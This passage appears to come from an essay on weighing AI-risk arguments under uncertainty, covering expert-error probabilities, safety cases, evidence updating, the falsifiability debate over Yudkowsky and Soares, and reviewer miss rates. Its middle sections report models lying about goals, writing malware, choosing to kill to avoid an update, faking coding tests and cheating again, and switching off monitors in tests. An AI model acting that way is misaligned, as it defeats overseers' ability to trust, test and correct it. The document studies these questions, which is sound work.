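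Most students still didn't report the objects missing from the film, and remembering a film is different from judging a plan, which a reviewer can reread. Someone who sat in on the meeting but never read the plan is more likely to be misled, and to recall some weeks later that the reviewers missed something.

### Putting a probability on expert error

You can take expert error seriously without assuming that it has happened. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how to do this for reports on catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only right if the report's argument is sound, and the experts who wrote the report might have made a mistake.

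Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The definition of conditional probability lets us rewrite each term as a product:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), so the reader has to estimate the rest. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, far larger than the one in a billion from the first, so the reader should think the catastrophe about a thousand times more likely than the report's estimate. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls the catastrophe impossible, since that only sets P(X | A) to zero.

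With these figures, the chance that the report is flawed starts at 0.1% and rises to 99.9% if the catastrophe happens.

Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields and settled on about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. One estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that top journals' papers get. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the real rate of serious flaws should be higher. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the sums are simple and a life may depend on them. Ord and colleagues guessed that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude. These comparisons are loose, and the rate at which reviewers miss flaws in AI safety plans needs evidence of its own. But a loose estimate of the probability of expert error is much better than setting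 it to zero or one.

They also split the ways an argument can go wrong into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the physics of the day didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and a bomb they expected to yield 4–8 megatons yielded 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A critic who suspects an unnamed flaw can at least say which kind she means. If she means the calculation, someone can redo it. Kelvin's kind of error is closest to the exploit argument, and checking his arithmetic would not have exposed it.

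### The colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, such as by making a stable black hole or a form of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. For an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, physicists had put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

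The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying us. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

Able physicists had passed a flawed safety argument with the planet at stake, which is about as strong an example as the reviewer argument could have. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The formula needs a separate number for P(X | not A) because a conclusion can hold up even when the argument for it is flawed, as this one did.

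Ord and colleagues asked how sure one would have to be that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was safe. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for that much confidence without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

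Many physicists would say that this takes a wild idea too seriously. One version of the objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that we know of no way that dropping a pencil could end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end it, and the two risks cancel. A critic therefore needs some reason to think that failure is more likely on one side than on the other. People who make arguments about AI usually try to give one, such as an account of how training produces deceptive models.

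Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, which answers another objection, that the exercise is hopeless because nobody can ever remove that chance. The main safety paper on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar charged black holes that matter would have stopped inside the Earth. If that was wrong too, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion fails only if all three arguments fail. This helps only to the extent that the arguments are independent, unlike the seven hidden keys, which one intruder could find in the same way.

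The adjustment is large even if the method is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The reported probability of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

### From colliders to AI plans

Nobody offers one in a billion for AI, so the formula works on larger numbers. Suppose a safety case for a powerful model implies a 1% risk of catastrophe. An outsider gives the case a 20% chance of being unsound, and thinks the risk would be 25% if it were. Then

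P(catastrophe) = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 5.8%

Her doubts about the experts have raised the risk almost sixfold, and most of the total now comes from the possibility that they are wrong. That could easily be enough to stop the deployment. If she instead assumes that the safety case is unsound, P(not A) becomes 1 and the risk rises to 25%. If she also assumes that any flaw would be fatal, the risk rises to 100%, because she has now set both of the probabilities that the argument is about to 1.

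She may reply that she made those numbers up, which is true, and the engineer would have had to make his up too. But now they can disagree about a specific estimate. If he says 5% where she said 20%, they can look at how often earlier safety cases turned out to be unsound.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this kind of accounting on a small part of a template safety case, which argues that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The claim in that part is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components, all of which must hold. They found that being 95% confident in the claim requires being 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident about future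 events, and a full safety case has many more parts.

They also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%. With some illustrative figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims that rest directly on evidence, the result was below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. The method gives only a lower bound on confidence, so a result of zero means that the argument guarantees nothing, and the claim might still be true.

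### Doubting an argument for doom

The formula applies to any argument, including one that concludes that AI will kill everyone. Ord and colleagues note that when an estimate is extremely high, uncertainty about the argument brings the probability down. They looked at arguments for safety because their subject was catastrophes that experts call very unlikely. Nearly any mistake in an estimate of one in a billion will mean that the true risk is higher, while an estimate of 99% has most of its room for error below it.

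Suppose someone has an argument that makes catastrophe 99% likely if it is sound. She gives it an 80% chance of being sound, and otherwise thinks catastrophe is 30% likely. Her overall probability of catastrophe should be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 85%. That is still terrifying, but it leaves a 15% chance of survival, compared with 1% if she assumes the argument is sound. On the logistic curve, a small improvement in the odds raises the chance of survival far more at 15% than at 1%, so the difference affects what she should work on.

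The formula also limits how far a single argument can move an estimate. Suppose someone claims that takeover is more than 98% likely, and that the probability would be 50% if the main argument for it were unsound. Even if a sound argument would make takeover certain, they would have to be more than 96% sure that the argument was sound. That much confidence is hard to justify for a long argument about a kind of machine that nobody has built. If a conclusion depends on seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%.

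A pessimist has a good answer, the same one the physicists used. If she has several independent arguments for doom, the others still hold when one fails, so P(X | not A) stays high. For instance, she may think that developers will probably fail to give an AI the right goals, and also that rivalry between companies would lead one of them to deploy a bad system even if others knew how to build a good one. Her opponent should then ask whether the arguments share a premise. If both depend on a misaligned superintelligence being able to defeat everyone else, a mistake about that would undermine both.

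People who worry about expert error often suspect only the experts they disagree with. Someone who says that the field of AI safety can't recognise a sound plan should also ask how well it can recognise a sound argument for doom, since neither has been tested against a real superintelligence. Trusting a mistaken safety argument may do more harm than trusting a mistaken argument for doom, but that doesn't make arguments for doom more likely to be sound.

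### If failure were certain

If failure is literally certain, help that only delays it can make the outcome worse, a consequence few pessimists would welcome. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would only let her climb higher before falling, and she would die when she might have just broken an ankle.

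The argument about AI runs in parallel:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (The authors suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so that we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

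It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this argument as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe, and they challenge readers to say which premise is wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on the first premise. Let D be the damage if AI fails now, and suppose a failure after more safety work would cause three times as much damage because the AI would be more powerful. Let q be the chance that AI still fails after that work.

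Expected damage without safety work = 1 × D

Expected damage with safety work = q × 3D

If failure is certain with or without safety work, q is 1 and safety work triples the damage. If safety work cuts q below one third, the expected damage falls below D. It is 0.6D when q is 20% and 0.15D when q is 5%. If failure was less than certain to begin with, safety work has to cut the chance to below a third of what it was, for example from 60% to under 20%. A rope might do this, but the chalk could not, because the story's premise is that she falls with or without it.

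The argument has some force even if failure isn't certain. At q = 50%, safety work still makes things worse, with expected damage of 1.5D. The threshold depends on how bad a later failure would be. If it would be a thousand times as bad instead of three times, the work has to bring the chance of failure below 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues think the damage could grow without limit, in which case safety would have to become almost perfect.

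They doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends at some point on people or devices that can only be made so reliable, such as the programmer who writes the safety code or the switch that cuts the power. Precision is also harder than destruction. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while a powerful machine can do great damage at random. And if AI strengthens both the safeguards and the threats, the threats will sometimes win by chance, and one such failure is enough for disaster.

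These reasons to think that q will stay high could be right, but relying on them makes the first premise an estimate. Whether failure is certain in the long run depends on how the yearly risk changes. A steady 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of failure within a century and over 99% within five centuries. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that failure ever happens is less than 2%. Fallible people and switches matter a great deal because they could keep the yearly risk from falling below some level. Even then, failure is certain only if people keep running systems that dangerous, and they could stop, as the climber could stop on a ledge. In a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader asked whether it simply assumed its conclusion. Another objected that the chalk analogy doesn't fit the main safety measure under discussion, which is to pause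 or halt AI development.

Elsewhere in the paper, the philosophers say that complete confidence in AI destroying humanity is unwarranted, because a superintelligence might ignore us as we mostly ignore ants. This is consistent with their first premise, which concerns a smaller disaster, but an AI that ignored us would be less likely to cause that disaster too. Once the first premise is merely probable, the conclusion depends on q and on how fast the damage grows. A safety measure that barely reduces the risk but reassures investors enough to speed up development could well do harm. One that reduces the risk tenfold is worth having unless the later failure would be more than ten times as bad.

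Starting from doom can also be harmless. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary, discusses an article in which Cappelen, Hawthorne and Goldstein reverse the usual order of reasoning. A decision-maker first assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then considers the ways humanity might be saved. Suppose there are four independent ways. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chance of doom is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 30% chance, it is 24%. The opening assumption doesn't affect the result, and someone who started from survival and listed the dangers should reach the same figure, as long as both lists were complete. In practice neither list will be complete, so starting from doom counts an escape nobody thought of as doom, while starting from survival counts a danger nobody thought of as safety.

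## Ask what observation would count against the claim

Whatever estimate someone starts with, the results of an investigation should change it. Suppose the engineer's company hires outsiders to search the approved plan for a fatal flaw. The critic says that finding one would show how hard alignment is. After three months, the outsiders report that they found none, and she says this only shows how well the flaw is hidden.

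If finding a flaw would raise her estimate of the difficulty, finding none must lower it, at least a little.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The researcher who imagined a surviving flaw has already run into the reason. When she weighted her two possible answers by their chances, the average came out at the 40% she started with. Yudkowsky gave this rule its usual name, conservation of expected evidence. For any hypothesis H and any possible finding E,

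P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

A person's estimate today is an average of the two estimates they might hold after the search. If one is higher than today's estimate, the other has to be lower.

The two changes can be very different in size. Suppose the researcher's estimate is 40%, she sees a 10% chance that the outsiders will find a fatal flaw, and she would raise her estimate to 85% if they did. Then an empty report should lower it to 35%, because 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40%. Now suppose she is 90% sure that they will find one. Success can't raise her estimate much, since she already expects it. If success would raise it to 44%, an empty report should lower it to 4%. The more confident someone is that a flaw will turn up, the larger the fall should be if it doesn't, compared with the rise if it does.

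The critic may reply that she never expected the outsiders to succeed, because outsiders miss flaws too. That position is consistent, but she has to state it before the report arrives. If she holds it, a report that finds no flaws should hardly change her view.

### Fill in the table before the test

A simple procedure makes it harder to cheat:

1. Say what "hard" and "easy" mean.
2. List the results that a review or test could produce, including the dull ones.
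3. Write down how probable each result is if alignment is hard, and how probable it is if alignment is easy.
4. Divide the first number by the second to get the likelihood ratio.
5. Run the test, and multiply the odds by the ratio for whatever happened.

Here, "hard" means that present methods would leave a superintelligence misaligned, and "easy" means that they wouldn't. The researcher starts at 40% and considers three tests. The figures are invented.

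| Test | Result | Probability if hard | Probability if easy | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "hard" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders search the plan | They find a fatal flaw | 30% | 5% | 6 | 80% |
| | They find none | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 33% |
| Staff give the model a fake chance to switch off its monitor | It takes the chance | 40% | 10% | 4 | 73% |
| | It leaves the monitor on | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 31% |
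| Customers chat with the model for a month | It is nearly always friendly | 99% | 99% | 1 | 40% |
| | It is often hostile | 1% | 1% | 1 | 40% |

She put 99% in both columns for friendly chat because developers train models to be pleasant and don't release unpleasant ones, whatever the models' underlying goals. The only other possible result is hostile chat, which must then get 1% in both columns. Both results have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither can change her mind about the difficulty of alignment after a month of chat.

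A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 shouldn't change anyone's estimate, whether they started at 5% or 95%. An optimist who cites a month of friendly chat has given no reason to lower the estimate, and a pessimist who calls the friendliness a mask has given no reason to raise it. Both are relying on their prior beliefs, so they would do better to argue about those.

The other tests can change her estimate. If the outsiders find nothing and the model leaves its monitor on, she should go from 40% to about 25%, provided the results are independent. A second team working from the first team's checklist would add little. A pessimist might object that a misaligned model would recognise the fake chance to turn off its monitor as a test, and leave the monitor on. That would raise the 60% in the table towards 90%, and the ratio towards 1. She and the pessimist could then investigate whether models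 can spot this kind of test, which is a much easier question than whether alignment is hard.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues say in a November 2025 essay that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is not falsifiable. According to the theory, training an AI by anything like present methods gives it strange preferences that nobody can predict, and once it is powerful enough it kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, so they ask instead what the theory predicts about AIs that already exist. If it predicts nothing about them, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

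The essay also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. It criticizes them for then maintaining that their views had been compatible with these developments all along.

The essay uses homemade cookies to answer a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that many possible goals could make an AI act nicely and that most of them would end badly. One could equally say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are ungenerous, but nobody estimates the risk of poison by counting possible motives. They rely on experience instead, since people have eaten a great deal of office baking and almost none of it was poisoned. Bringing cookies has a likelihood ratio near 1, because a poisoner would bring them too.

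This is a good argument against treating nice behaviour as sinister, but a weaker argument that AIs are safe. It relies on the fact that very few colleagues are poisoners, and someone who thought one in three was would not eat the cookies. Nobody has a comparable base rate for hidden goals among powerful AIs.

### Why they discount friendly behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own reasons in the book's online supplement, on the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose odd drives happen to produce helpful behavior under typical conditions. Both would act helpfully on a typical day. A model's insistence that it is friendly is also weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it said so. Both behaviors are therefore expected from either AI, as with the researcher's 99% in both columns.

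One analogy comes from evolution. Early humans were good at passing on their genes, which might have suggested that they wanted to. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply.

So Yudkowsky and Soares look for cases in which the two AIs would behave differently, and they find several in unusual or high-pressure situations. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-propagating malware. In a fictional scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked the results of coding tests, apologised when a user caught it, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Chatbots have also encouraged users' delusions, although the same models will explain that this is harmful when asked about it in the abstract.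 Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that goals other than friendliness are at work, but they accept that a model may just lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation.

They offer these cases as support for the theory. If the bad behaviour raises their confidence in it, a record of honest behaviour under pressure would have had to lower that confidence, so the theory does predict something about present models. Barnett and colleagues also treat the theory as testable when they argue that the same cases count against it. They say the failures fit "human drives" better than "alien drives", because Hitler was a real person and people flatter and cheat too.

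Some critics suspect that a clean record would hardly have moved Yudkowsky and Soares. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that lessons from today's models may not apply to superintelligence, perhaps because a new kind of AI replaces those models. If they don't apply, the alarming cases are as weak as evidence as the reassuring ones, and most of the case for doom has to come from theory.

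### What defenders say in reply

The most detailed reply comes from S.K., a pseudonymous commentator who annotated the essay passage by passage. S.K. writes that some failures don't look human at all, such as when OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which got users to post messages about it online. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort in a superintelligence, since controlling them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader of the forum version of the essay by Barnett and colleagues agreed that alien preferences are a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish wishes would be dangerous too. If that is right, a failure can count against the "alien" part of the theory without counting against the danger.

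Millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one planning to kill everyone. According to the essay, the theory would most naturally predict such plots. S.K. replies that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing from trying. A misaligned AI that understood its position would therefore behave much like a harmless one. This makes the absence of plots about equally likely whether or not AIs are misaligned (a likelihood ratio near 1).

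That is a fair answer for weak AIs, but it becomes less convincing as AIs grow more capable. At some level of ability between helpless and unstoppable, some misaligned AIs ought to misjudge their chances and get caught. Defenders of the theory should say roughly what level they expect that to be. If they would treat the absence of failed attempts as neutral evidence at every level short of a successful takeover, then it is fair to call their theory unfalsifiable.

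Other readers defended arguments that don't start from experiments. They argued that if someone can describe a strategy by which a capable AI would deceive its trainers, that is a reason for concern even before any model can carry it out. One commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss it as contrived. Such reasoning can raise the estimated probability of deception, but how often training would produce a deceptive AI is a separate question, as it is for the unsafe policies in *The Alignment Trap*.

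Evolution is another point of dispute. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can only adjust a genome, which holds much less information than a brain, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Developers should therefore get much closer to what they train for, just as a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably raises people who condemn it. A commenter answered that developers make these adjustments using a simple scoring rule and a simple updating rule, which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to change every parameter doesn't help much if nobody knows what to change it to. Researchers can at least test this argument before superintelligence exists, by training models on known data and seeing how well anyone predicts what they will do in unfamiliar situations.

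### Credit for predictions

Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting how current AIs misbehave. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that researchers had already seen such behaviour. In 1998, two of them rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a target but didn't penalise it for steering away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot earned its reward for staying on a track by driving up and down the same straight section. Anyone who knew the field could have predicted similar behaviour, whether or not they expected doom.

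Evidence favors one view over another only if the two predicted different things. Events so far have favored Yudkowsky's warnings over the view that powerful AI was impossible or very distant. They have done much less to test his warnings against the view that powerful AI is coming but developers will manage to align it, because those two views predict much the same things until AIs become far more capable. For the same reason, pleasant chatbots don't favor the optimists' view over his.

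Yudkowsky has answered demands for nearer-term predictions by saying that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. Physicists know this from measuring vast numbers of such atoms, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligences. In other cases, knowing the end point also helps predict the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next Tuesday to see it. It is reasonable to ask someone who is 98% sure of doom for a few predictions of that kind.

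### Three ways to be untestable

"Unfalsifiable" can mean that no possible observation would bear on a claim. One example is the claim that an AI has evil wishes that never affect its behavior or internal processes. We can ignore such a claim because the AI would act the same way whether or not it were true. Few people would make it outright, but a critic can drift into it by insisting, whenever a test finds no evil motive, that the motive is just better hidden.

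More often, people use the word for claims that nobody can test yet. Vojtech Kovarik, an AI researcher, imagines people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker, knowing nothing of the outside world. They see that things fall down. Someone proposes Newton's theory that all objects attract one another. This looks worse than the theory that things simply fall down, because it is more complicated and the chairs show no sign of attracting the table. It also seems to make no prediction that anyone in the bunker could check.

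One reader pointed out that the people in the bunker could test the claim. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish hung small lead balls from a wire and measured how far the wire twisted when he put heavy lead balls beside them. The bunker has room for this experiment, and its inhabitants lack only the idea for it. Kovarik accepted the point, though he suspected a sceptic in the bunker would explain the twist some other way. Anyone who thinks a claim about AI is untestable should at least spend some time looking for a comparable experiment.

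A third group of claims is too dangerous to test directly. Building a superintelligence by present methods would show whether it kills everyone, but if it did, nobody would be left to learn from the result. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (*Extinction Risks from AI*, 2024) argue that nobody should run this test unless they are already confident that the hypothesis is false. They add that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many levels of power at which mistakes are survivable, which would make safer tests possible.

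Being hard to test doesn't make a claim about AI less likely to be true. If nobody can test whether superintelligence would be lethal, nobody can test whether it would be safe either, and the same difficulty can't be evidence against both. But it does undermine confidence in either claim. Raising a probability from 20% to 98% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of almost 200, and lowering it from 20% to 0.1% takes a ratio of about 1 to 250. Without such evidence, that confidence rests entirely on a theoretical argument.

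### What a useful model would have to contain

If the real experiment is too dangerous, researchers could try to study a simplified model instead. Kovarik and his co-authors ask what such a model would need, and they illustrate their method with a rocket that Alice has built. Bob says it will miss the Moon because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model could leave out much of the physics and still test Bob's claim, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the length of the journey.

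They then applied the method to the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. They examined the argument that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal can gain by taking the world apart for resources, that enough of this would kill everyone, and that restrictions won't hold a powerful enough AI. They derived five conditions for a model that could test this argument.

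| The model must | Reason | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Be a serious attempt to describe the real thing | Otherwise its results show nothing about the world | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| Build ideas such as "harm" out of simpler parts | The argument says that people can't specify such ideas exactly | A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" |
| Let the AI alter or dismantle almost anything | The AI is supposed to gain by doing so | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
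| Include an outcome that represents extinction | The argument ends there | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Offer some way round restrictions | The argument says that restrictions fail | A copy of the Earth built in *Minecraft* |

An AI could get around restrictions by influencing other agents, copying itself, altering safeguards that are part of its world, or using workings of that world that its designer doesn't know about. A model needs to include only one of these routes to meet the condition. But testing the exploit argument requires the last one, because that argument is about holes nobody foresaw. A simulation that its designers understand completely can't show whether an AI would find something they had overlooked.

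Each condition makes the model more complicated. The real world meets all five, but nobody can work out an AI's best strategy in it and prove the answer is right. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all the conditions would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. If so, extinction from AI might be "invisible" to present scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

If the danger would be invisible, the lack of evidence is just what we should expect, but that only gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't support a high estimate. The three researchers also point out that their argument assumes unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice, and that it may be possible to break the argument into parts and study each in a simpler model. A model that fails the condition about extinction might still show whether restrictions hold.

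### A risk estimate that came down

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who worries about misalignment, has lowered one of his risk estimates. At the start of 2024 he gave a talk on three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. In one, a large enough model would become a coherent agent with goals of its own during pre-training, the stage at which it learns to predict text. He put the probability of catastrophe from this at 5–10%.

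He lowered it to 1–5% in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025. He and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that training a model purely to predict should produce a predictor, however far developers scaled it up. Developers had since scaled models up a great deal, and the argument had held. Going from 10% to 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, and going from 5% to 1% about 0.19. So he was treating the observations as roughly two to five times as probable if the danger wasn't there. He didn't lower it to zero, because the pattern might still break at a larger scale.

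Hubinger adds that he never expected most of the trouble to come from pre-training, and his 2024 figures support this. He gave 10–15% to a model picking up a misaligned character during reinforcement learning, the later stage at which developers reward it for good results, and 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Pre-training was already the smallest of the three risks, so readers can check that he didn't start playing it down only after the worry failed to come true. A sceptic could still say that the concession was easy to make, because it lowers his total only slightly. Adding the three ranges, which ignores any overlap, gives 35–50%, and if the other two figures stayed the same, his revision brings that down to 31–45%.

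A later experiment shows why a claim must be stated precisely before deciding what counts against it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pre-trained language models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Pre-training clearly affects alignment, but this result gives Hubinger little reason to raise his estimate again, because a predictor that imitates the AIs it has read about is different from one that develops its own goals. The result is more relevant to his worry about misaligned characters, and it suggests a way to reduce that risk.

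Hubinger thinks that today's models are mostly well aligned, but that this is little evidence about his largest worry. In late 2025, developers had done little training on long real-world tasks, so he would have expected no sign of a problem yet, whether or not one was coming. He proposes to look for it early by deliberately creating the conditions for it in models that researchers can study safely. If models trained at length to run simulated businesses didn't start to seek power or fake good behaviour, his 20–25% estimate should fall. The models might be faking well enough to pass, so he also wants tools that can read their internal workings. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned without being better at hiding the act from such tools.

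## Measure how often expert review misses serious flaws

The miss rates in the examples so far are made up, but real ones exist for medical reviewers and cryptographers. A critic who suspects that the engineer's reviewers missed something could start from those rates, which are high enough to justify a good deal of suspicion.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to insert errors into a document, send it to reviewers, and count how many they report. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% on average. In a 1998 trial at an emergency-medicine journal,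 reviewers missed two thirds of the ten major errors in a made-up paper.

Training reviewers helped little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes openness in peer review, the trained reviewers found more major errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. They were also more likely to recommend rejection. All the papers in the trial were badly flawed, so rejecting them was right, but the trial can't show whether training also makes reviewers reject sound papers. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

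The 70% is the miss rate for each error, not the chance that a reviewer passes a flawed paper, because finding one serious error is enough reason to reject. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of spotting each serious error would miss all of them only 4% of the time in a paper with nine, but 70% of the time in a paper with one. The engineer's plan is probably closer to the single-error case, because his team has already fixed the flaws it knows about.

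The *BMJ* reviewers also varied a lot in how many errors they spotted. On the first paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on problems in academic publishing. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same independent chance of spotting each error. Reviewers who gave the flawed papers favourable reports tended to notice less. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted that patients were assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

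Counting errors can make reviewers look worse than they are. In an earlier *BMJ* test, editors planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. One of the reviewers, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look for more, which the editors never asked her to do. She scored at most three out of eight, even though she had done everything a reviewer needs to do to keep a flawed paper from being published.

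There is also little evidence that reviewers do better with real errors than with planted ones. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to search the tables and figures of a published heart trial for discrepancies, meaning statements that couldn't both be true. There were 39, including percentages that were impossible for the number of patients and check-ups recorded for patients who had already died. The average reader missed 95% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

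Half of these readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent only about 20 minutes. They were volunteers, and many later admitted they had looked at the trial's conclusions instead of checking its tables. A paid team with a month to examine a safety plan should do much better. But even the readers who weren't students found a median of zero discrepancies, although many of the discrepancies could be found with simple arithmetic.

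The type of error matters too. A small study of 45 reviewers and 12 articles, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that the *BMJ*'s review process dealt well with errors in how a study was done but was much worse at detecting errors in the thinking behind it. If alignment plans mostly fail because of wrong ideas about what training does to a model, the medical figures may be too optimistic.

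A trial with planted errors can't measure how often reviewers miss flaws that nobody has imagined yet, because somebody has to think of an error before planting it. Measuring that requires taking designs that experts have approved, waiting several years, and counting how many turn out to be broken.

### Codes that passed review

Cryptography has good data on this. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 proposed systems for encrypting or signing messages, all designed to resist attack even by quantum computers. It invited cryptographers to try to break them, and many did try. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many were broken. He isn't neutral, since he entered designs himself, helped break several others, and has long criticised how NIST runs the competition. But he lists every design and every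 attack, so anyone can check the count.

He calls a design "broken" if someone has publicly shown that breaking it is easier than searching for the key of AES-128, a standard cipher. He considers only the original 2017 version of each design, with its smallest proposed settings, and counts doubtful cases as unbroken. His totals are as of November 1, 2023.

| Designs | Number | Broken | Share broken |
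|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST selected for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The critic needs two numbers, the flaw rate and the miss rate. The flaw rate was at least 48%. The first round of public review, which lasted about a year, exposed 21 of the 33 flawed designs and missed 12, a miss rate of 36%. With these two rates, the formula gives the 25% in the table, which is the chance that a design that passed review is flawed. All three percentages are minimums, because some of the designs still standing may be breakable.

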